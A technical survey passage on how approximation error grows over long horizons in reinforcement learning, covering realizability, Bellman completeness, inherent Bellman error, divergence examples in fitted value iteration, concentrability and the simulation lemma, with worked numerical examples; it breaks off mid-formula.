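# Misspecified function classes and the growth of error over long horizons in reinforcement learning

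## What a guarantee promises and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, observes a state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The agent has to learn from this experience how to earn as much total reward as possible. Most problems of interest, from backgammon to elevator control, have far too many states to treat one at a time, so the agent has to generalise. Its designer fixes a function class beforehand, and the agent picks the function in that class that best fits its data. The class might be all linear functions of some chosen features, or all functions that a neural network of a certain size can compute.

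Theorists have proved many guarantees about how good the learned behaviour will be after a given amount of data. Nearly all of them assume that the function class contains the true function. In practice it seldom does, and the class is then called misspecified. A slight misspecification does little harm in ordinary prediction, but in reinforcement learning the same small error can grow with the number of decisions, linearly in some settings and exponentially in others.

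### Decisions, values and backups

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The horizon H is the number of decisions in one run, or episode.

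The running example is a chain of states numbered 1 to H. In each state the agent can advance or quit. Quitting gives a reward of ½ and ends the episode. Advancing gives no reward and leads to the next state, except in state H, where it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The best policy always advances and gets a total reward of 1.

A policy's value function gives the expected total future reward from each state, and its Q-function gives it for each state and first action. For the best policy, these are written V* and Q*. On the chain, V* equals 1 in every state, while Q* equals 1 for advancing and ½ for quitting. An agent that has Q* does not need to plan, since it can take the action with the highest value in its current state.

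Many papers set no fixed end to an episode and instead multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Rewards much more than 1/(1−γ) steps away then count for little, so 1/(1−γ) acts as an effective horizon. Discounting can change which action is optimal. On a chain of three states with γ = 0.9, advancing from state 1 is worth 0.81 and is still better than quitting. With γ = 0.7, advancing is worth 0.49, and the agent should quit at once.

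The optimal value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ · expected V*(next state) ]

With a fixed horizon and no discounting, γ is 1. The right-hand side can be computed for any function V, and this computation is called the Bellman backup, written T. Value iteration starts from an arbitrary function and applies T repeatedly. On the three-state chain without discounting, the start (0, 0, 0) becomes (½, ½, 1), then (½, 1, 1), then (1, 1, 1). The value 1 at the end of the chain moves back one state per backup.

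When the state space is huge, computing exact backups at every state is infeasible, so fitted Q-iteration uses regression instead. For each recorded transition, it forms a target equal to the reward plus the current estimate at the next state. It then fits a function from the class to these targets. Training an estimate towards a target that contains an estimate is called bootstrapping.

### The form of a guarantee

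A finite sample can always mislead, so the usual guarantee is probabilistic. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the standard definition of a "probably approximately correct" algorithm as one that, with high probability, returns a policy whose value is within a chosen distance of the optimum after a stated number of episodes. That distance is the target accuracy, written δ here. Steier, like many others, writes it as ε and uses δ for the probability of failure. The number of samples needed depends on how the agent gets its data. In offline learning, it has a fixed dataset and no further contact with the environment. In online learning, it collects data by acting. With a generative model, it can query a simulator at any state and action.

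If the class does not contain the truth, more data will not remove all of the error. For this case Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, write the general bound as

error of the learned function ≤ α · ε + statistical error

The misspecification error ε is the distance from the true value function to the nearest member of the class. As the data grow, the statistical error vanishes and leaves an error of α · ε. The approximation factor α is the ratio of the learner's error, given unlimited data, to the error of the best function in the class. A factor of 1 is as good as the class allows. If values lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, a factor of 100 gives an error bound of 1, which any estimate between 0 and 1 already satisfies.

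For an error in values to reduce reward, it must also change the agent's choices. On the chain, an agent in state 1 that underestimates the value of state 2 by 0.4 still advances and loses nothing, but one that underestimates it by 0.6 quits and loses ½.

### What the class must contain

Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true object, which makes ε zero. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, state it for value learning as Q* ∈ F, along with a second condition, Bellman completeness, which requires that the backup Tf is in F for every function f in F. Completeness matters because fitted Q-iteration regresses onto the backup of its current estimate, not onto Q*. For each of those regressions to have a correct answer in F, F must contain the backup of every one of its members. For finite classes under discounting,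 completeness implies realizability, because repeated backups stay in the class and get closer to Q* each time until they reach it.

Adding functions to a class can destroy completeness, though it never destroys realizability. In the three-state chain without discounting, the class containing only V* = (1, 1, 1) is complete, because the backup of V* is V*. If we add the function (0, 0, 0), the class is still realizable because it contains V*, but it is no longer complete, because the backup of (0, 0, 0) is (½, ½, 1), which is not in the class. Adding (½, ½, 1) does not restore completeness, because its backup is (½, 1, 1), which is also missing. Adding (½, 1, 1) as well makes the class complete again, with four members.

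Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe a general repair of this kind. It adds backups to the class about H times, computed in every decision process that might be the true one, and the class grows only mildly. But it requires a list of candidate environments, and people often turn to value learning because they have no such list. Jiang and Xie observe that in supervised learning, the remedy for a badly fitting class is a richer one, which at least doesn't make the best fit worse. Here a richer class may violate completeness more than the original did. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism about adding a single function, which one would hardly expect to make the learning problem much harder. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) describes completeness as very restrictive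 and unlikely to hold in practice, yet seemingly necessary.

The class of linear functions is complete when the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, because the backup of any function is then linear in those features. Brantley and Kakade, in *RL with Linear Features*, order the assumptions used for linear classes from a Q* that is only close to linear, through an exactly linear Q* and linear Q-functions for all policies, up to completeness. They mark only completeness as sufficient. The order is not strict, because Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* that completeness and linear Q-functions for all policies do not imply each other.

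The inherent Bellman error measures how far a class is from complete. It is the largest distance between the backup of any function in the class and the member nearest to that backup. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) adopted this measure because the ordinary distance between class and target is inadequate. In some simple problems, fitted value iteration diverges even though the class represents the target exactly. The class {(1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0)} on the chain has a misspecification error of zero because it contains V* = (1, 1, 1). Its inherent Bellman error is ½, since the backup of (0, 0, 0) is (½, ½, 1), which differs from its nearest member, V*, by at most ½ in any state.

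That figure is based on the largest error over states, the measure Zanette and colleagues use. Munos and Szepesvári use a weighted average instead, and with equal weights on the three states the root-mean-square distance is about 0.41. The two norms can differ far more. Suppose 1% of the data comes from state 3, and a function is exactly right in states 1 and 2 but off by ½ in state 3. Its worst-case (L∞) error is 0.5, while its average error under the data distribution μ, in the L2(μ) norm, is 0.05. Amortila and colleagues see a use for both norms. The average norm counts only states in the data, which is natural when the aim is to estimate a function. Worst-case accuracy holds whichever states the agent later visits, and an algorithm that uses the estimate as a component often needs that. A class that is ε-accurate in the worst case is ε-accurate on average under every distribution, but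 the converse is false.

### Why regression tolerates a wrong class

Supervised learning fits a function from inputs to labels. Suppose that the class consists of the linear functions of d features, that the best of them misses the truth by ε in root mean square, and that the labels carry independent noise of variance σ². Least squares takes the vector of n labels and projects it onto the d-dimensional space of vectors that linear functions can produce. Of the n directions in which the noise can point, the projection keeps d, and this noise adds σ²d/n to the expected mean squared error. The part of the true function that the projection discards is exactly the part that no linear function could have represented, and it adds ε². The total is

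mean squared error = σ²d/n + ε²

So the error is of order d/n + ε², and the misspecification enters with a factor of 1.

This calculation measures the fit's error on the same inputs used to produce it, the setting in which *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) gives the σ²d/n term. For fresh random inputs, a term of order d/n requires further conditions, such as bounded inputs and a bounded target. *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors* (2020) states that with no assumption on the distribution, any method that returns a linear function can do arbitrarily worse than the best linear function. Under the usual conditions, a wrong class adds no more error than its own misfit, because training minimises the same average error that is used to test the result.

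When the test inputs follow a different distribution, this protection goes. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, let each input be up to C times as frequent in the test as in training, and take ε as the worst-case misspecification. Least squares over a finite class F then has a squared test error of order

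C · ε² + C · log|F| / n

More data shrinks the inflated second term but not the first, C · ε². An error of that size can occur even when the class contains only two functions.

For example, suppose that in the chain 1% of the training data comes from state 3, and that the class contains the function (0.95, 0.95, 0.95), which is off by 0.05 everywhere, and the function (1, 1, ½), which is wrong only in state 3. Both have a mean squared training error of 0.0025. If the second is made slightly more accurate, least squares will choose it even with unlimited data. On state 3 alone, where C is 100, its squared error is 0.25, a hundred times the first function's. An error of ½ in state 3 is also just enough to make quitting in state 2 look as good as advancing.

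### The two things reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, such a shift arises from the agent's own choices, which determine the states it visits. A newly learned policy therefore visits states in different proportions than the policy that collected the data. Suppose the data come from an agent that tosses a fair coin at each state of a long chain to decide whether to advance or quit. It reaches state 20 once in 524,288 episodes on average, while the best policy reaches it every time. Concentrability, a bound C on how many times more often any policy can visit a state and action than the data-collecting policy does, is over a million on this chain.

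In supervised learning, held-out data make it easy to estimate any candidate's error. The counterpart for policies is importance sampling, which ignores states and reweights each recorded episode by how much more likely the candidate policy was to produce it than the policy that collected the data. According to Jiang and Xie, the data this needs can grow like B^H, where B is the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. In their example with one state and two actions, a moderate dataset should be enough to evaluate any policy, because every sequence of actions passes through the same state. Importance sampling still needs exponentially many episodes there if the data policy acts at random and the candidate does not. Value functions avoid this exponential growth when the data cover the relevant states well.

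The other change is their drawback, because the targets contain the learner's own estimates. Jiang and Xie give an identity in which the error in a policy's estimated return equals the sum of the gaps between the estimate and its backup along the path that the policy takes. For the policy that always advances on the three-state chain, with the estimate (0.7, 0.8, 0.9), each value differs from its backup by 0.1, so the estimate at the start is off by 0.3. Errors that add up this way grow linearly in H.

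Linear growth depends on keeping the gaps small, which completeness makes possible. Brantley and Kakade show that under completeness the error at one step is at most the error at the following step plus new statistical error. Without completeness, the backup of an estimate may lie outside the class, and the regression has to project it back. Zanette and colleagues note that when the inherent Bellman error is not small, each round of backup and projection may multiply the error by a constant factor. If this happens at every step, the error grows exponentially in H.

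Both changes leave a visible mark on the bound that Jamieson, in *Fitted Q-Iteration*, derives for offline learning with rewards between 0 and 1. Let there be n transitions for each of the H steps, let I be the inherent Bellman error in the average norm, and let p be the allowed probability of failure. The regression at each step leaves a mean squared gap of at most 20H² ln(2|F|H/p)/n + 3I². Adding the gaps along the paths of the optimal and the learned policy gives a factor of 2H. Passing from the data distribution to the states on those paths costs a further √C. The learned policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at most

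2H√C · ( √(20H² ln(2|F|H/p)/n) + √3 · I )

With H = 10, C = 4 and I = 0.01, the part of the bound that more data cannot remove is 0.69, out of a possible return of 10. In regression, a misfit of 0.01 would have added 0.01 to the error. The bound's constants are loose, so for a class of a million functions and p = 0.05, the statistical part falls to 0.69 only at about 130 million transitions per step.

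The bound depends on the inherent Bellman error, I, not on the distance from Q* to the class. If the class for the chain contains only Q* and the zero function, the bound exceeds the largest possible reward, even though fitted Q-iteration working back from state 3 would find Q*. The algorithm can therefore still succeed when I is too large for the bound to guarantee it.

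## Early bounds on value error and the first divergent examples, 1993 to 2010

The bound in Jamieson's lectures combines results developed over more than a decade. In the early 1990s, researchers were training approximate value functions, which worked very well in backgammon but failed elsewhere. They did not know whether a small error in a value function could ruin the policy derived from it.

### Acting on a slightly wrong value function

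Suppose that an estimate V differs from V* by at most ε in every state. The agent acts greedily on it, which means that it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value at the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that from any starting state this greedy policy falls short of the optimum by at most

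2γε / (1−γ)

They built on a result in a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas and tightened it by a factor of γ.

The proof looks at the state s where the greedy policy loses most. Call that loss L, the optimal action there a, and the greedy action b. The agent prefers b, so

r(s,a) + γ · E_a[V] ≤ r(s,b) + γ · E_b[V]

where E_a[V] is the expected estimate at the next state after action a. Putting V* in place of V changes each side by at most γε. Taking b once and acting optimally afterwards therefore costs at most 2γε. But the agent goes on acting greedily, which costs it at most L more from the next state, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

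With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and an approximation error of ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.98, about 2% of the maximum return of 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent loses at most twice the discounted approximation error at each step, and these losses add up over an effective horizon of 100 steps.

No better bound is possible under the same assumption. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and an agent in state A can either wait, with a reward of −0.0198 per step, or move to state B, with a reward of 0 for the move and for every step afterwards. Both states have an optimal value of 0. If the estimated values are 0.01 for A and −0.01 for B, waiting seems to be worth −0.0198 + 0.99 · 0.01 = −0.0099, and moving seems to be worth the same, 0.99 · (−0.01) = −0.0099. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting will wait forever and lose a discounted total of 0.0198/(1 − 0.99)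 = 1.98.

For Q-functions the bound is 2ε/(1−γ), and the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give the argument. A Q-function already includes the immediate reward and the discounting, so its error enters the comparison of actions undiscounted.

Singh and Yee also warn that a policy with a small loss in value can still fail completely at its intended task. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 500 steps ahead is worth only 0.0066 now, so a policy that never reaches it loses less than 0.01.

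Williams and Baird pointed out in 1993 that ε can't be computed in practice without knowing V*. Given a model, one can instead compute the Bellman residual, the largest gap between V and its own backup TV. Munos, in *Finite-Time Bounds for Sampling-Based Fitted Dynamic Programming*, lists a bound on the resulting policy's loss of 2/(1−γ) times this residual. With γ = 0.99, a function within 0.01 of its own backup therefore gives a policy that loses at most 2, but such a function is hard to find.

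### Where the second factor comes from

An algorithm usually has to build V by repeated backups, and each backup adds an error of its own. Approximate value iteration computes

V_{k+1} = T V_k + e_k

where the error e_k is at most ε in every state. Write ‖·‖∞ for the largest absolute value over states. The exact backup T is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the ‖·‖∞ distance between any two functions by at least a factor γ. Since V* is its own backup,

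‖V* − V_{k+1}‖∞ ≤ γ · ‖V* − V_k‖∞ + ε

Each round discounts the old errors and adds a new one. In the long run they add up to ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1−γ). Putting this in place of ε in Singh and Yee's bound gives

2γε / (1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) thus comes from the rounds of learning and the other from the steps of acting. This is the standard bound in Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's textbook *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1996). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 198. If values cannot exceed 100, no policy can lose that much, so the bound is vacuous. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require an error below about 0.00005 in each round.

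Approximate policy iteration has the same bound. This algorithm estimates the value function of its current policy, switches to the greedy policy for that estimate, and repeats. If the estimate is off by at most ε, the new policy can be up to 2γε/(1−γ) worse than the old one. Each round multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most γ and adds at most that amount, so the distance eventually settles at no more than 2γε/(1−γ)².

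The quadratic growth requires the iterates to keep changing. If value iteration reached a fixed point, so that V_{k+1} = V_k, the final function would be within ε of its own backup and the loss would be at most 2ε/(1−γ). But value iteration may never reach a fixed point, because each round introduces a new error.

### Whether the quadratic bound is tight

Many people thought the bound too pessimistic for practical use, although Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had constructed a decision process in which approximate policy iteration reaches it. Scherrer and Lesner (2012) showed in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that approximate value iteration also reaches the bound in that process.

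The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Nothing happens in state 1. In any other state i, the agent can move down to i−1 free of charge, or stay put at a cost of

2ε · (γ + γ² + … + γ^{i−1})

The best policy always moves, and V* is 0 everywhere. Value iteration starts from V*. In round k, the error is −ε in state k, +ε in state k+1, and 0 elsewhere.

After round 1 the estimates are −ε in state 1 and +ε in state 2. In state 2, moving then seems to be worth −γε, and so does staying (−2γε + γε). In round 2 the backup passes these errors up one state, where new errors with the same signs add to them, so the estimates are −(1+γ)ε in state 2 and +(1+γ)ε in state 3. This wider gap makes staying look as good as moving in state 3, even though the penalty for staying is larger there. The tie moves up one state per round, and each time the agent can break it the wrong way and stay forever.

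With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, staying in state 2 costs 0.0198 per step, or 1.98 in total. Staying in state 70 costs 0.99 per step, or 99 in total. So after 69 rounds, with every reward between −1 and 0 and no error above 0.01, the greedy policy can lose 99 out of a possible 100. Further up the chain, the cost of staying exceeds 1 per step, and the total loss approaches 198.

Scherrer and Lesner chose these errors by hand. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, found the same growth with errors that come from a function class. They studied state aggregation, which sorts the states into groups and learns one value per group. If V* varies by at most e within any group, the learned values are within e/(1−γ) of V*, and the greedy policy loses at most 2γe/(1−γ)². They proved that both bounds hold with equality in some example. A modest misspecification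 can therefore cause a loss quadratic in 1/(1−γ), even when the algorithm converges and knows the environment exactly. They applied the method to Tetris with a discount factor of 0.9999, for which 2γ/(1−γ)² is about 200 million. They commented that such wide margins are a severe weakness of the theorem, though real problems may seldom come near the worst case.

### Policies that change over time

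The tight example works because the agent repeats one mistake forever. Value iteration produces a new greedy policy in every round, and normally the agent keeps only the last. Scherrer and Lesner propose keeping the last m policies and running them in a loop, the newest first and the oldest last. As the number of rounds grows, the loss is then at most

2γε / ((1−γ^m)(1−γ))

For m = 1 this is the old bound. As m grows it falls towards 2γε/(1−γ), which is linear in the effective horizon.

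This is because V_k is built by successive backups, each using a different greedy policy. Up to an error of order ε/(1−γ), V_k is therefore the value of following the newest policy for one step, the policy before it for the next step, and so on. It can be a much poorer estimate of the value of following the newest policy at every step.

In the numbered chain, the newest policy stays only in state k+1 and moves in every other state. The policy before it stays only in state k. An agent that starts in state k+1 and loops over all the policies, newest first, incurs the penalty for staying once. It then follows the older policy, which moves it down from k+1. From then on, the state where each policy stays is one below the agent's position, so the agent keeps moving. At γ = 0.99, its total loss starting from state k+1 is at most 1.98, however large k is.

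This approach takes more memory because the agent must store m policies. With m = 100, the bound at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 is 3.1, compared with 198 for a single policy. About 1/(1−γ) policies are enough to bring the bound within a factor of 1.6 of its limit. Scherrer and Lesner got the idea from finite-horizon problems, where the agent already has a separate policy for each step and the loss grows only linearly with the horizon. Jamieson's bound is for a finite horizon, which is why its factor is 2H rather than H².

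### Divergence with the true function in the class

All of these bounds assume a limit on the error per round. Least squares, the most natural way to fit a function to a backup, does not provide one. In the same 1996 paper, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave an example with two states, no decisions and no rewards. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. The true value of both states is 0. The function class has a single feature, equal to 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so with weight w the estimates are w and 2w. The weight w = 0 represents the true value function exactly.

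Each round of least-squares value iteration takes the current weight w and backs it up. Both states lead to state 2, whose estimate is 2w, so the target is 2γw in both. The new weight w′ has to make w′ and 2w′ as close as possible to these targets, which means minimising

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw, or

w′ = (6γ/5) · w

If γ is above 5/6, the weight grows in every round unless it starts at exactly w = 0. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 1.188, so after 100 rounds the weight is about 30 million times its starting value. The example has no sampling noise, and its misspecification error is zero.

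The backup and the regression each shrink the estimate by one measure but can enlarge it by the other. The backup reduces the largest value from 2w to 2γw, but least squares then raises the value in state 2 to 2.4γw, because no function in the class has the same nonzero value in both states. In root mean square, the backup multiplies the function by 1.26γ, which can enlarge it, and the regression then shrinks it by about 5%. By either measure, the full round multiplies the estimate by 1.2γ. As Munos describes the general problem, dynamic programming contracts the largest error and statistical regression controls an average error, but the combination need not contract either.

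Leemon Baird had published a divergent example in 1995, also with linear functions that could represent the optimal value function exactly. In a milder and still earlier example by Bertsekas (1994), the weights converged, but to a poor estimate, even though the function class contained a good one.

### Two ways to restore convergence

The regression in the two-state example gives both states equal weight, although a process that starts in state 1 spends one step there and all the rest in state 2. If a fraction p of the data comes from state 1, the same calculation gives

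w′ = γ · (4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p) · w

The multiplier is again 1.2γ when p = ½, but it is γ when p = 0, so the weight then shrinks to zero. At γ = 0.99, the iteration converges if less than about 3.9% of the data comes from state 1. An agent that restarts from state 1 once every hundred steps collects only about 1% of its data there, well below that limit.

*Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proved general convergence and error results for temporal-difference learning with linear functions. At each step of a process, this method moves its estimate of the current state's value towards the reward plus the next state's estimated value, discounted by γ. It converges if states appear in the data as often as the process visits them in the long run, but it can diverge if the sampling ignores the dynamics. According to lecture slides from Tulane University, the error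 of the estimate it converges to is at most 1/(1−γ) times that of the best linear function. This factor is finite but grows with the effective horizon.

This theorem covers evaluating one fixed policy. When an agent is searching for a better policy, its behaviour changes as it learns, and so do the right sampling frequencies. In offline learning, the agent cannot adjust these frequencies at all. The weights also affect the final policy. For state aggregation, Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* derives bounds on the policy's loss that favour weighting each state by how often the resulting policy visits it.

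The alternative is to restrict the function class. Geoffrey Gordon (1995), like Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, considered fitting methods that never increase the largest difference between two functions. Gordon called them averagers, and examples include state aggregation and nearest-neighbour smoothing with fixed centres. A backup followed by such a fit is still a contraction, so the iteration converges. The loss is at most 4γ/(1−γ)² times the distance from V* to the nearest function that the fit leaves unchanged. A class that represents V* well is therefore sufficient, with no condition on the backups of its other members.

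Munos and Szepesvári doubted that this advantage was worth much. A designer who does not know V* cannot tailor a function class to it and has to rely on general properties such as smoothness. Restricting the choice to averagers also excludes neural networks and least squares on general features, the methods people most wanted to use.

### From the worst state to the average state

A bound in terms of the largest error has little practical use for methods that fit value functions by regression, because regression controls only the average error. In 2003, Rémi Munos derived bounds for policy iteration that use an average error instead. *Error Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2005) did the same for value iteration.

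Before taking any maximum, the method bounds the final policy's loss in each state separately. This loss is at most a discounted sum of earlier errors, averaged over states that the agent might reach from there. The sum includes both paths under the optimal policy and paths under the sequence of greedy policies that the algorithm produced. If every error is at most ε, every average is too, and adding the discounts gives 2γε/(1−γ)² again. But one can also keep the averages and compare them with the average error on the data.

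If no state is more than C times as frequent on the agent's paths as in the data, the root-mean-square error along the paths is at most √C times that on the data.

Chen and Jiang credit Munos's 2003 paper with the original definition of concentrability, which entered the theory as an assumption. The simplest version requires that, from any state and under any action, the probability of each next state is at most a constant C times its probability under μ. Noise in the transitions helps keep C small because it spreads the probability over many next states. In a continuous space, deterministic transitions put all the probability on a single point, which makes C infinite.

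Szepesvári and Munos (2005), in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, also used a weaker version that can allow deterministic motion. Let c(m) be the largest factor by which any sequence of policies can concentrate the agent on a state after m steps, relative to μ. Then

C = (1−γ)² · Σ m γ^{m−1} c(m)

The weights add up to 1, so C is an average of the c(m), with the most weight on states about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. C is finite as long as c(m) does not grow too fast.

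The same paper also assumed a small inherent Bellman error, though the term first appeared in the 2008 journal version. There, Munos and Szepesvári used it to explain the divergent examples. In the two-state problem, the backup of the function with weight w is 2γw in both states, and the nearest function in the class has values 1.2γw and 2.4γw. The root-mean-square gap is about 0.63γ|w|. Since w can be any number, the inherent Bellman error is infinite, and the bound does not rule out the divergence that occurs.

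### A full bound and what its factors pay for

Munos and Szepesvári analysed fitted value iteration with a generative model. In each of K rounds, the algorithm draws N states from μ and simulates every action M times from each. It averages the results, takes the best action's average as the target, and fits a function to the N targets. Suppose that all functions in the class are bounded by V_max, and let I be the inherent Bellman error in root mean square under μ. In the arrangement of Munos's tutorial notes, the final policy's loss, in root mean square over a chosen distribution of starting states, is with high probability at most

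2γ/(1−γ)² · √C · ( I + S ) + O(γ^K · V_max)

The statistical error S is of order (D/N)^{1/4} + (1/M)^{1/2}, up to logarithmic factors, where D measures the size of the function class and is about d for linear functions of d features.

The factor 2γ/(1−γ)² accounts for error accumulating over rounds of learning and steps of acting, exactly as in the worst-case bound. As in Jamieson's bound, √C accounts for the difference between the states in the data and those on the agent's paths, and I accounts for backups that fall outside the class. The last term is the remaining effect of the starting function after K rounds.

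Part of S depends on M because the algorithm takes the maximum of noisy averages, and that maximum is too high on average. If two actions are both worth 0 and a single simulation of each returns 1 or −1 with equal chance, the larger of the two results averages ½. Repeating the simulations reduces this bias but uses up samples. When a budget of n samples is split in the best way, S shrinks like n^{−1/6}, compared with n^{−1/4} for ordinary regression analysed in a similar way, so halving S takes 64 times as much data instead of 16. Munos and Szepesvári expected that learning Q-functions would remove this inefficiency, and Chen and Jiang later proved a better rate.

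For γ = 0.99, C = 4 and I = 0.01, the part of the bound that more data cannot reduce is 396, although the maximum possible is 100. For γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of 10, it is 3.6 and the maximum is 10. Jamieson's bound gave 0.69 for a horizon of 10 with the same C and I. Most of the difference between 3.6 and 0.69 comes from having a separate policy for each step.

The inherent Bellman error I can be made small when rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the state. The backup of any bounded function is then smooth, to a degree that does not depend on the function, so a class rich enough to approximate all functions of that smoothness has a small I. Munos and Szepesvári use this to prove that fitted value iteration approaches the optimum if the class grows with the data at a suitable rate. Enlarging a class can destroy completeness, but in a smooth environment a sufficiently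 rich class is nearly complete again, which partly answers that objection to larger classes. The argument requires transition probabilities that overlap for neighbouring states, so it does not cover deterministic motion.

### Learning from one trajectory, and sharper constants

A generative model is a strong requirement. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008) avoided it in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* by using a single recorded trajectory of a fixed policy. Their algorithm evaluates each new policy by looking for a function with a small Bellman residual.

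Minimising the squared difference between the estimate and the sampled target is a biased way to minimise the Bellman residual. Suppose a state leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, with no reward and no discounting. Its correct value is ½. Every sampled target is off by ½, so the correct function gets a squared error of ¼ although its true residual is zero. Antos and colleagues therefore fit a second function to the same targets and subtract its squared error as an estimate of the noise. Chen and Jiang point out that this estimate is reliable only if the class used for the second fit contains the backup. The method therefore still needs a condition close to completeness, even though it avoids repeated regression onto backups.

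*Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) made the average-error bounds less pessimistic in two respects, one of which concerns C. Earlier versions of C used the largest ratio between the agent's state frequencies and those in the data. The paper showed that the root mean square of this ratio over the data is enough, so a state with a huge ratio matters little if it is rare in the data. In the paper's example, 1,000 states form a chain, the data are uniform, and a policy drifts towards state 1. The largest ratio rises to 1,000, but the root mean square rises only to about 32. In general, for N states and uniform data, the factor in front of the error falls from order N^{1/2} to order N^{1/4}, which for 10,000 states is a change from 100 to 10.

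The other improvement is that Farahmand and colleagues weight each round's error by a power of γ that depends on how long ago it occurred, whereas earlier bounds used the largest error of any round. At γ = 0.99, an error made 500 rounds before the end has less than 1% of the weight of one made in the last round. They recommend using more samples, or a more powerful function class, in the later rounds.

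These bounds kept the factor 2γ/(1−γ)² and still required both coverage and small errors in fitting backups. Munos had suspected that no sample-based method could work without concentrability. In 2019, Chen and Jiang confirmed that a condition of this kind is necessary. They proved that if nothing restricts the dynamics, a polynomial number of samples is not enough for learning, even with the most favourable data distribution. They also conjectured that realizability is too weak to replace completeness, which others later proved.

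## Errors that change which states come next: learned models and copied policies, 2002 to 2019

An agent can avoid bootstrapping by learning a model of the environment, meaning an estimate of the transition probabilities, and planning with it, or by copying an expert's actions. Both the model and the copied policy are trained by supervised learning, with recorded next states or actions as labels, so no target contains the learner's own estimates. Errors still grow with the horizon, because a wrong prediction or action leads to a different state, and later predictions or actions continue from that state.

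*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the gap between real and simulated reward at a given step into two parts. Response error comes from assigning the wrong reward to the right mix of states, and state-displacement error comes from the simulator having the wrong mix of states by that step. Response error has the same bound at every step, so its total is at most linear in the horizon H. State-displacement error can grow from step to step, so its total can be quadratic in H.

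### The simulation lemma

The standard result on learned models measures their error in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If two distributions are within ε in total variation, the expected values of a function whose range has length R differ by at most εR.

Suppose that a model's next-state distribution is within ε of the true one for every state and action. Rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. Fix a policy, and let V_h be its true expected reward from step h to the end and V̂_h the same quantity in the model. The reward at step h cancels, which leaves

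V_h(s) − V̂_h(s) = ( E_true[V_{h+1}] − E_model[V_{h+1}] ) + E_model[ V_{h+1} − V̂_{h+1} ]

The bracket compares the expected value of one function under two distributions. Only H−h steps remain, so V_{h+1} lies between 0 and H−h, and the bracket is at most ε(H−h). The last term is at most the largest gap at step h+1. Working back from the final step, where the gap is zero, gives a total of

ε · (1 + 2 + … + (H−1)) = ε · H(H−1)/2

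or about H²ε/2. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the model can misjudge the policy by 4.95 out of a possible 100. With H = 200, the figure is 19.9 out of 200.

One factor of H counts the steps at which the model can err, and the other is the reward still to come at that point. The second factor depends on the environment. If the true values of any two states differ by at most u at every step, u can replace H−h in the proof, and the bound becomes uHε. The bound therefore grows linearly with H in an environment where the agent soon recovers from any bad state.

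A policy that is optimal in the model may not be optimal in reality. Its loss is at most twice the bound, 9.9 in the first example, because the model can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one, each by as much as the bound.

The name comes from Kearns and Singh (2002). *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* uses the lemma to analyze an algorithm that explores an unknown environment. The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. When the counts for a state are high enough, it treats the state as known, and the lemma guarantees that a plan confined to known states earns nearly the same return in the real environment as in the estimated model. Their condition was stricter than the modern one because it required each transition probability to be accurate, with a tolerance that shrinks with the square of the number of states. But they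 kept separate estimates for every state, so more visits always reduced the error. If the learner instead chooses from a function class that lacks the true dynamics, ε cannot fall below the error of the best model in the class.

The quadratic bound overcounts, because it lets the model go astray again at every step, even after it has already done so. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead tracked how much the two state distributions still overlap. The overlap shrinks by a factor of at worst 1−ε per step, which gives the bound

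H − (1 − (1−ε)^H) / ε

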